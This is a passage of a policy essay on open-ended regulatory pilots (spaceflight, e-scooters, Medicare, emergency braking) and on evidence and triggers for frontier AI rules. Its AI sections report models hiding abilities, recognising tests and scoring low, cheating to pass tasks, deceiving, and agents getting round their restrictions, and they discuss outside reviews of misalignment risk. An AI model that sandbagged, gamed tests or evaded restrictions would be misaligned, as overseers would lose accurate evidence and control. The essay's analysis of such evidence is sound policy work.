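The learning period has an exception that works somewhat like a trigger. The FAA may restrict or prohibit a design feature or operating practice that has caused a serious or fatal injury, or that contributed to an event that posed a high risk of one. In principle, the agency can therefore act after a near miss.

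The exception lets the FAA regulate only the feature or practice involved, and does not require it to act. In 2014 a test flight of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo killed one crew member and injured another, the kind of event the exception covers. The general bar stayed in place, and the following year Congress told the FAA to help the industry develop voluntary standards. The Congressional Research Service warns that a prominent accident could still push Congress and the FAA into writing rules quickly, whether or not they are ready. The FAA would handle that pressure better if it had already drafted a rule, but the learning period discourages drafting.

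### The case for waiting longer

Spaceflight operators have a reasonable argument that their industry is too small to regulate in detail. By late August 2024, Blue Origin, SpaceX and Virgin Galactic had carried 78 passengers and 17 of their own employees and founders, according to Aerospace America. None of the passengers died. By the method used for driverless cars, 95 safe trips rule out only a death rate above about 3 per cent, and the evidence is even weaker because people on the same flight share its risks.

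Space passengers also know more about the danger than most people who live with a new technology, because companies must tell them about the risks in writing. Pedestrians at risk from scooters get no such warning. The launch licence protects people on the ground.

The small numbers are a good reason not to base a rule on accident rates, but they also mean that waiting for those rates could take decades. Showing that fewer than one passenger in 1,000 dies would take about 3,000 trips without a death. Engineering standards, such as those for how a life-support system should handle a failure, do not need that many flights. GAO found in 2024 that the industry had been slow to write such standards. The FAA's industry advisory committee replied that the pace matched the industry's minimal growth. Critics of the bar think that letting it expire would push companies to work faster. It would probably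 help, since a company has more reason to agree on a standard when the alternative is a federal rule it did not write.

### Who benefits from a long pilot

Participants in a pilot often have more to lose from its end than outsiders have to gain. An advisory committee to the FAA reported that its members who operate human spaceflights unanimously considered the learning period crucial. In *Extend the Learning Period and Preserve Informed Consent*, the Alliance for Space Development asks for at least eight more years.

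Repeated short extensions protect rental scooter companies from competitors but make it risky for them to invest. The ban on private scooters makes these companies the only legal suppliers, and the 2022 extension was open only to existing trial areas (Move Electric, *Rental e-scooter trials to be extended until May 2024*). But a company benefits less from this protection if it may have to remove its scooters in two years. Thorpe (2025), in *England extends e-scooter trials but operators face continued uncertainty*, describes a cycle of short extensions, and the number of trials had fallen to 18 by 2025.

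### Evidence that does not add up to a decision

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, has run the largest set of open-ended trials of this kind. Since 2005, under a policy called coverage with evidence development, it has covered some promising treatments only if patients receive them as part of approved data collection. Zeitler, Gilstrap and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage With Evidence Development*, found 27 such programmes up to 2022. In four, Medicare dropped the data requirement after 4 to 12 years and continued to pay for the treatment. In two others, it withdrew the national policy after 10 and 13 years and left the decision to its local contractors. The other 21 were still running.

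Zeitler and colleagues blame the extensions on the lack of a timetable and of any agreed definition of success. They found no feature of a programme that predicted how it would end. For example, Medicare had dropped its data-collection requirement for implanted defibrillators but kept it for a type of heart valve, although both devices had a few large manufacturers, published results and clear research questions.

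Some programmes had no way of producing an answer. In 2011 Medicare agreed to cover home oxygen for patients with cluster headaches, a severe form of headache, if they were in approved studies. Nobody set up a study, so patients effectively had no coverage for ten years. Companies had little reason to pay for a study because oxygen promised little profit.

At the other extreme, one programme had 34 approved trials and registries. Separate studies can each answer a different question well and still be hard to combine into one decision. England's scooter trials have a similar problem because each local authority could add its own requirements. A difference in casualties between two towns might therefore come from the rules, the streets or the riders. In 2025 the department was still trying to learn how local conditions affected the results. It could have measured at least the effect of speed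 limits by telling some towns to set a lower limit and others to keep the higher one.

Long programmes can still be useful. *Research Derived From Medicare's Coverage With Evidence Development Program* (Janda, Moneer and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of 116 approved studies had reported results by July 2023, although fewer than a third were complete. The studies had produced 556 papers, many of them cited in clinical guidelines. Some of that research might have happened anyway, but doctors clearly learned from it. Medicare's difficulty was turning the results into decisions.

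### New versions, new questions

Replacement heart valves show how a changing product keeps a pilot open. In transcatheter aortic valve replacement, or TAVR, a doctor passes a new valve through a blood vessel instead of opening the chest, as surgeons once had to. Medicare began covering TAVR with an evidence requirement in May 2012. A 2019 review kept the requirement but gave hospitals more flexibility.

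In June 2026 Medicare proposed to end the requirement to collect evidence on patients whose narrowed valve causes symptoms and to begin one for patients without symptoms, according to the American College of Cardiology's *CMS Proposes Updates to TAVR National Coverage Determination* (2026). SCAI (2026), a society of doctors who perform valve procedures, asked Medicare to also keep collecting evidence on newly approved valves and some other uses, which could mean a new study for every new valve model.

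Medicare's proposal sensibly closes the question that 14 years of data can answer and opens a separate one for the new patients. Software regulators could do the same by settling the rules for an established use and requiring new evidence only for changes that might alter the risk. But a company can describe a large change as a small one, so someone else has to judge which changes need new evidence.

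### Delaying a rule that already exists

Regulators also extend the time before a finished rule takes effect, as the European Union has done with parts of its AI Act. In 2016, most large carmakers voluntarily pledged to make automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when its driver fails to, a standard feature. Congress ordered a binding rule in 2021, and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, issued it in 2024 and gave large manufacturers until September 2029 to comply.

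On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying its automatic emergency braking mandate to September 2031. The agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that preliminary tests of 2025 models found problems at high speed and in low light. The rule requires the systems to work at up to 90 miles an hour and to avoid vehicles and pedestrians in a range of tests. The extension is not final and is still open for public comment.

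Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary because carmakers already had more than five years to comply and 90 per cent of new cars have some form of automatic emergency braking. That figure includes systems that would fail the new standard, so the pledge had spread the technology without ensuring that it worked well enough.

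NHTSA's reason is better than any in the scooter table except Covid, because it is based on a measurable shortfall. But tests of 2025 models are weak evidence of what carmakers could build by 2029, especially since the deadline is one of their main reasons to improve. NHTSA could have kept the 2029 date for the parts of the standard that current cars nearly meet and delayed only the high-speed and low-light tests.

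### Trials that ended on time

Stockholm tested a charge on driving into and out of the inner city from January to July 2006. Legal disputes had delayed the start, but the end date stayed the same. The city then switched the charge off. Residents narrowly voted for it in September, and it became permanent in August 2007.

The city had set a target beforehand, a cut of 10 to 15 per cent in peak traffic on the busiest roads, so residents could judge the results against it. The trial had a fixed end date, and the vote forced a decision. Because the city switched the charge off, it would not return unless the city acted, and residents could compare the streets with and without it. Seven months was long enough because traffic responds to a charge within weeks, but it would have been too short to judge the effect on a rare kind of accident.

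The latest Medicare heart valve review also finished on time. Cardiac Interventions Today's *CMS initiates national coverage analysis on TAVR* gives the timetable Medicare announced when it opened the review in December 2025, with a proposal due on 15 June 2026 and a decision by 13 September. The American College of Cardiology's *ACC, STS and SCAI Issue Joint Statement on TAVR National Coverage Determination* (2026) confirms that Medicare had finalised the decision by 11 September. But the timetable applied only to the review, and nothing had forced Medicare to start it. The review took nine months, but the decision came more than 14 years after the evidence requirement began.

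### What would stop the extensions

The Netherlands published its criteria for covering medical devices before trials began. All the parties to a trial signed an agreement that stated how effective the device had to be to get permanent coverage, and what would happen if it failed or the data were too poor. *Coverage with evidence development schemes for medical devices in Europe* (Federici, Reckers-Droog and colleagues, 2021) found no such rule in the other six countries with programmes. Of 24 European trials with a known outcome, 22 ended with continued coverage or an extension. This might be because officials choose promising devices, or because withdrawing one is hard. Even the Dutch reported little or no experience of refusals, so it isn't clear that the agreements changed any outcomes.

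Demanding terms can also put companies off. A separate Dutch programme for medicines, which began in 2019, was expected to admit two a year but fell short. Four companies turned down an invitation, according to *Coverage with evidence development for medicines with insufficient evidence of clinical benefit*, and one company said collecting Dutch data was not worth the time and money.

**Hiring an independent evaluator** makes the evidence more trustworthy, but someone still has to make a decision. England hired evaluators for its scooter trials and has extended the trials twice since their findings appeared in December 2022. Congress required an independent assessment of the learning period, then ignored its main recommendation. Requiring decision-makers to respond to the evaluation by a set date, with reasons, would help more than a second evaluation.

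**Setting an automatic expiry date.** Citeline's *Medicare Coverage With Evidence Development Mandate Expires After Four Years* describes a bipartisan Senate bill that would have limited Medicare's evidence requirements to four years. That is probably too short for many treatments, since the programmes that ended in ordinary coverage took 4 to 12 years. An expiry date also does little if renewal is easy. The spaceflight bar has always had one and has been extended repeatedly.

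**Choosing what happens if nobody decides.** This default affects who wants a decision and who would rather wait.

| Programme | If nobody acts | Who gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicare evidence requirements | They continue | Hospitals that already qualify, and Medicare, which pays for fewer treatments |
| Scooter trials | Rentals lose their legal basis in May 2028 | People who want scooters off the streets |
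| Spaceflight learning period | The FAA may start writing rules in January 2028 | Passengers, though operators would face no new rule for years |
| Emergency braking | The rule applies from September 2029 | Pedestrians and other road users |

A default works best when it puts pressure on whoever can produce the missing evidence. If Medicare's requirements expired and full coverage followed, a manufacturer would have little reason to finish a study that might go badly. The stakes can be high. Healthcare Dive reports that TAVR valves brought in 74 per cent of sales for Edwards, a leading maker. If coverage ended when the requirements expired, Edwards would have a strong reason to finish its studies. But the same default would have hurt headache patients, because no company had a reason to run a study for them.

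Medicare could therefore use the strict default where a manufacturer stands to profit, and pay for the research where nobody does. Patients would still need protection if a company gave up on a treatment that helped them. For example, those already receiving it could be allowed to continue.

People also have to believe that the default will happen. After five extensions, scooter companies have little reason to expect the rentals to stop in May 2028, and ministers have little reason to worry about the deadline.

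## Can evidence about frontier AI keep up with the models?

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, change so quickly that evidence about them can be out of date within months. By contrast, an electric scooter sold today works much like one from 2020, so casualty figures from the first year of England's trials are still useful.

The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it has an even chance of completing. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not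 the time it spends on them. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

METR (2026) found that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Recent growth has been faster, with a doubling time of four months according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article also reports that METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found some abilities still growing exponentially.

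### How long evidence takes

METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model. Between mid-November 2025 and early May 2026 it added ten models to its plot, but it still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. METR (2026) published a pre-release test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, after ten business days of access. The test relied mainly on information Anthropic provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview.

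Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, also become less useful as models approach the top score. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 40 per cent at the end of 2025 to 94 per cent by September 2026. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated how long the others would take. Timing people gets more expensive as models improve, because testing better models requires longer tasks.

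The table compares some real delays with the growth in the time horizon over the same period.

| Process | Time taken | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's measurement of one model | about 2 weeks | 5% | 8% |
| METR's controlled trial of AI coding tools, from first task to publication (2025) | 5 months | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
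| Medicare's latest heart valve review | 9 months | 2.4 times | 4.8 times |
| Journal publication of Gans's 2024 paper on AI adoption | about 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| US emergency braking rule, from Congress's order to the final text | about 2.5 years | 20 times | 181 times |

The last row simply extends the two growth rates, and nobody knows whether either can continue for that long. Even so, a single measurement can keep up with the models, while better models have probably replaced the ones covered in a trial or journal article.

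### Forecasts have mostly been too slow

A regulator could make up for slow evidence with good forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of AI forecasts against what happened. The public and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

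Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters, but often still not fast enough. Todd expected a FrontierMath score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. Most forecasters expected the 80 per cent time horizon, a stricter version of METR's measure, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached that in April. In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these in September 2026.

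These misses are not independent, because most come from one mistake that Todd admits. When growth sped up after 2024, forecasters expected it to fall back towards the older trend. Todd also chose which forecasts to score, but the essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again* records a similar miss. Its median guess for the 50 per cent horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours in February.

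Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) checked the 2025 predictions of AI 2027, a scenario they helped write. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to 75 per cent. A regulator relying on the typical expert would therefore have acted too late, and one relying on AI 2027 somewhat early.

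### How early a trigger has to be

If a rule starts to take shape only when AI becomes dangerous, it will arrive too late. Suppose officials decide that AI agents become dangerous at a time horizon of D hours. If the horizon doubles every d months and a rule takes T months to bind, the horizon will grow by a factor of 2^(T/d) in the meantime. The trigger therefore has to be at

trigger = D / 2^(T/d)

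With a lead time of 24 months and a doubling time of six months, the horizon doubles four times before the rule becomes binding, so the trigger has to be set at one sixteenth of the danger level. If the danger level were 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, the trigger would be ten hours. The table shows how the trigger changes with the lead time and the doubling time.

| Lead time | Trigger if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Every 6 months | Every 4 months |
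| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 119 hours | 113 hours | 95 hours |
| 12 months | 49 hours | 40 hours | 20 hours |
| 24 months | 15 hours | 10 hours | 2.5 hours |

The lead time also has to include the time it takes to notice that a model has crossed the threshold. If testing and review take three months, the trigger falls from ten hours to seven.

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, had already passed two of the three 24-month triggers. So a legislature that treated 160 hours as the danger level would probably be too late with a law that needs two years. If it had already passed the law and only had to give three months' notice, it could set the trigger near 100 hours, and the exact doubling time would hardly matter. Shortening the lead time is usually easier than predicting AI progress accurately.

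### When the inputs are wrong

Suppose officials assume the horizon doubles every six months and set the trigger at ten hours. If it actually doubles every four months, it reaches 160 hours after 16 months, eight months before the rule binds. If it doubles every eight months, the rule binds eight months before it is needed. Given Todd's results, underestimating growth seems the more likely mistake, and it is also more dangerous.

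Nobody knows the danger level, but disagreement about it matters less when time horizons grow quickly. Two officials who put it at 40 and 160 hours differ by two doublings, which take a year if the horizon doubles every six months and eight months if it doubles every four. The same applies to measurement errors. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of METR's analysis, while a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At a six-month doubling time, that factor equals about seven months of growth.

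Unsteady growth is a bigger problem. In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). If growth doubled in speed halfway through a 24-month lead time, the horizon would double twice in the first year and four times in the second. The trigger would then have to be set at 1/64 of the danger level, instead of the 1/16 that the formula gives.

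Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI itself. If that is right, growth may speed up further as AI does more of the research. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The 80 per cent estimate is uncertain because METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of that evidence, so outsiders can't check it. Growth could also slow. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected spending on computing and staff to grow more slowly in future.

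Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not reflect equal gains in AI ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes and tasks taking 30 were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the formula is better supported for long tasks.

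The formula also assumes that the time horizon tracks harm. Unlike most real work, METR's original tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations. METR's November update gives similar evidence for tasks that need judgement, as METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

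Part of Naam's gap may come from real-world tasks that nobody could have completed, and the benchmark figures are estimates. The gap is still large enough to matter for forecasts of office automation. It is less reassuring about hacking, because an attacker can keep trying, while an employee needs a tool that works nearly every time. An attack with a 5 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts. Attackers can also pick the targets that suit the AI best.

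### Evidence that expires

Evidence about most technologies accumulates, but whether a finding about frontier AI lasts depends largely on what it showed. If researchers show that a model can do something dangerous, later models can probably do it too, but a finding that it can't may hold only until the next release. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 RAND exercise in which teams played terrorists planning a biological attack, and having a language model made little difference to their plans. That was useful evidence about the models of the time, but a regulator in late 2026 should not rely on it.

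The same applies to how much AI helps people at work. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. The trial used tools available between February and June of that year, and METR had issued an update to the study by the time of its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

Tests also tend to understate what a model can do. METR has to choose the software that runs a model and gives it tools during testing, and a poor choice can make the model look weaker. Once models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, it can no longer show how much better one model is than another. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability. But models also sometimes cheat to pass a task, and METR's staff check for this because it would make a model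 look more capable than it is.

There is no record of AI catastrophes to sample. Carpenter and colleagues contrast AI with medicine. When a regulator worries that a new drug may damage the liver, doctors already know how to recognize and count liver damage, so the only open question is how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI, some possible disasters have never happened and no one has thought of others, so more years of data about ordinary use would not supply the missing evidence.

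Their remedy is to write detailed scenarios and have insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a street corner in Atlanta. The scenarios would help officials notice dangers they had missed and compare risks on the same terms. But the probabilities would still be judgements, and underwriters have no AI disasters to check them against.

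### METR's review of Anthropic

A review from October 2026 shows how little current methods can establish, even when a company cooperates. In August, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which covered its models as of 15 July. One section dealt with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. It argued, in part, that experience with its earlier models made severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. It also listed reasons it could be wrong: models might be hiding abilities, abilities might change suddenly with scale, and models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

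Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

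The agreement that the risk was low depended on the model's limited ability, so it weakens with every improvement, and Anthropic had already introduced a newer model, Mythos 5.1, by the time the review came out. The conclusion might have carried over to the next model if the risk had been low because monitoring reliably caught bad behaviour. The review was also fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

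On 5 November, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report expressed less certainty about this, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The first public sign from an outside reviewer that the models might already have crossed a warning threshold therefore came nearly four months after the date the report covered.

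This was not the only delay. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's February report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 8 May. The same day, METR added a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, to its plot and warned that its tasks were too short to measure such models reliably.

### Evidence that lasts

Some evidence stays useful much longer. The August report also disclosed that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous requests. That is evidence about how a company checks its own safeguards, and a new model does not make it obsolete. Similarly, the driverless cars that kept passing school buses after a software update showed that a company can wrongly believe it has fixed a fault.

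Incident records can stay useful for longer than test scores if they show the same kind of failure in several companies' products. METR's president, Chris Painter, discussed such patterns across the industry, along with an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter, 2026). If agents from different developers get round their restrictions in similar ways over several generations, a regulator has some reason to expect the same from the next generation. The regulator still needs to know how much people were using the agents, since incidents may have risen only because use did.

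Organisations also change more slowly than models. According to Todd, most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, even though they badly underestimated its progress in mathematics. AI assisted with 5.7 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, more than the roughly 4 per cent they had expected but still a small share. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' view that people and institutions determine how quickly AI is adopted.

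A hospital regulator can learn a lot from a two-year study of how doctors use AI advice, such as whether they stop checking it when they are busy. By the time the study is published, its figures for the AI's accuracy will be out of date, but its findings about how doctors behave probably won't be. Two years would be far too long for a regulator trying to find out whether models can help someone break into the hospital's computers.

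## Which measurements could trigger a binding rule?

Officials who can't get lasting evidence about the next model can still decide now what they will do if a measurement reaches a certain level. In AI policy this is called an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer must delay release or further development until they are. Companies can adopt such commitments voluntarily, and regulators could make them binding.

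In Karnofsky's main example, the trigger is a model's ability to guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon capable of mass casualties. A developer whose model can do this must reliably prevent even determined users from getting that help, and must store the model's files so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even keep it.

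People who disagree about the danger can accept the same commitment. Someone who expects the capability next year will expect safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive will expect companies to do little beyond testing. But they have to agree on a measurement, and every candidate produces some false alarms and misses some real dangers.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, compares the laws that use it. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, while California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶. New York's law also has a condition that training cost more than $100 million, and it covers models trained on the outputs of a model above the threshold, a technique called distillation.

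A rule based on compute can apply before a dangerous model exists, because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts training. Compute is also easy to count. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn criticise the measure but accept the need for a clear threshold, since a test with several subjective parts would leave companies unsure whether the law applied to them.

Compute is a flawed trigger because it measures effort, and developers keep learning to do more with less. Suppose they need only a quarter as much compute each year to reach the same ability. A model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in 2026, which is below even the EU's threshold. Companies are also spending more on compute, so unremarkable models cross that threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the EU's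 threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the European Commission had not committed to one.

Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more models that should be covered. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in early December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Unless the state laws count some computation that this figure leaves out, California's threshold misses most recent models from Anthropic, a leading developer.

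Companies can also stop training just short of a threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that this would leave some models more error-prone than necessary. Regulators could instead cover any company whose total spending on AI research or computing passes a set amount. A spending rule is harder to avoid by changing how one model is trained, but it gives regulators even less information about any particular model.

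### Capability tests

A capability test tries to measure a dangerous capability directly. In Karnofsky's ideal experiment, one group of novices would get basic laboratory equipment and an AI model, another group would get the equipment and a search engine, and researchers would count how many people in each group produced a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can replace the weapon with a harmless organism that is about as hard to make. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by AI developers, describes a similar test in which novices simulate the main steps with and without a model.

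These experiments are slow and expensive, so most developers rely on sets of questions that are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that can't answer them probably can't guide a novice, but one that answers them all may still be unable to do so. The tests are therefore good at clearing weak models but poor at judging strong ones.

The choice of threshold matters just as much. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 86.4 per cent by 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 per cent. A rule triggered at 95 per cent would never have taken effect, while one triggered at 85 per cent would have taken effect in 2023 and applied to nearly every leading model since.

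Karnofsky recommends a buffer, with safeguards starting when tests suggest the capability is near. This provides lead time but causes some false alarms.

If a high score brings new duties, a company has a reason to want a low one. It could get one by prompting the model badly, withholding useful tools or testing an early version. Karnofsky therefore wants skilled testers with enough time to get the model's best performance. A model that recognises a test may also score low, even if the company isn't trying to lower its score. Scores can also be too high when a model has memorised similar questions from the internet.

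### What happened to the companies' own triggers

By 2024, three leading developers had published frameworks along these lines. Anthropic committed to pausing release and development as needed to keep its safeguards ahead of its models' abilities. OpenAI said it would release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and would stop developing any model whose risk was "critical". Google DeepMind said it would either pause or adopt extra protocols, which gave it more discretion.

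The triggers worked best when companies could afford the response. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards it had reserved for models that could substantially help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this, but it could no longer rule it out. OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence. Both companies chose caution, and both could keep selling the product.

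A pause is far more burdensome. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on. In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and The Next Web reported that the organisers cited the February decision. Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a company acting alone, and it is also a good argument for a binding rule, which would stop its competitors at the same time. The critics have a point too, since a promise that a company can withdraw as the condition for pausing gets closer gives the public little protection.

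Another critic, in *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, imagines commitments people might have written in 2020, such as pausing if AI systems deceived people or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have now done such things or come close, so the critic concludes that companies should pause. But conditions written afterwards are easy to fit to events, and these would treat deception in a staged experiment the same as deception in ordinary use. The critic also admits that nobody knows which safeguards would be appropriate, so the commitment says little about what companies should do once its conditions are met.

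Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. The company also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic described the delay as proactive, so it shows that a company will sometimes slow down voluntarily, but it is not evidence that a threshold can make one do so.

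### Incidents

A regulator could instead wait until something goes wrong. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) presents eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applies them to ten incidents. Five qualified for a response, two qualified for a lower-level alert, and three did not qualify for either, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which the AI's role was clear, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign.

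Existing laws mostly require companies to report incidents only after harm occurs. Under California's law, the theft of a model's files counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer might know about the theft but never learn what the thieves did with the files. Countries have to report a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization without waiting for an outbreak, and Gomez and colleagues recommend the same approach for stolen model files, help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model. That would remove most of the delay, but some reports would be about thefts that lead to no harm.

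Laws that assess incidents one at a time also miss small harms that add up. The chatbot Grok generated sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Any single image might rate as a moderate harm, and California's law has no provision for combining them. EU rules already require financial firms to combine computer failures that share a cause.

Some harms have no starting date. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger that fires whenever such harm exists would be permanently on. Gomez and colleagues would have it fire when the harm changes abnormally, for example by rising from 0.07 to 0.1 per cent. This is workable, but it treats the starting rate as normal even though nobody has decided that it is acceptable. It also needs figures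 on use, which were missing for every driverless-car company except Waymo.

Rules triggered by incident counts reward companies for not looking for incidents. A developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than a careless rival, so a regulator that only counts reports would penalise the more careful company.

### How well a model predicts text

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a new measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

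log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower score is better. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37 per cent, and a score of 0.76 means 47 per cent. Pachocki put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and wrote that a model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know which ones.

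Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published eight days later, also called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers can measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text. A trigger based on perplexity could therefore take effect before anyone outside the company uses the model. Perplexity also reflects gains in efficiency, which compute thresholds miss.

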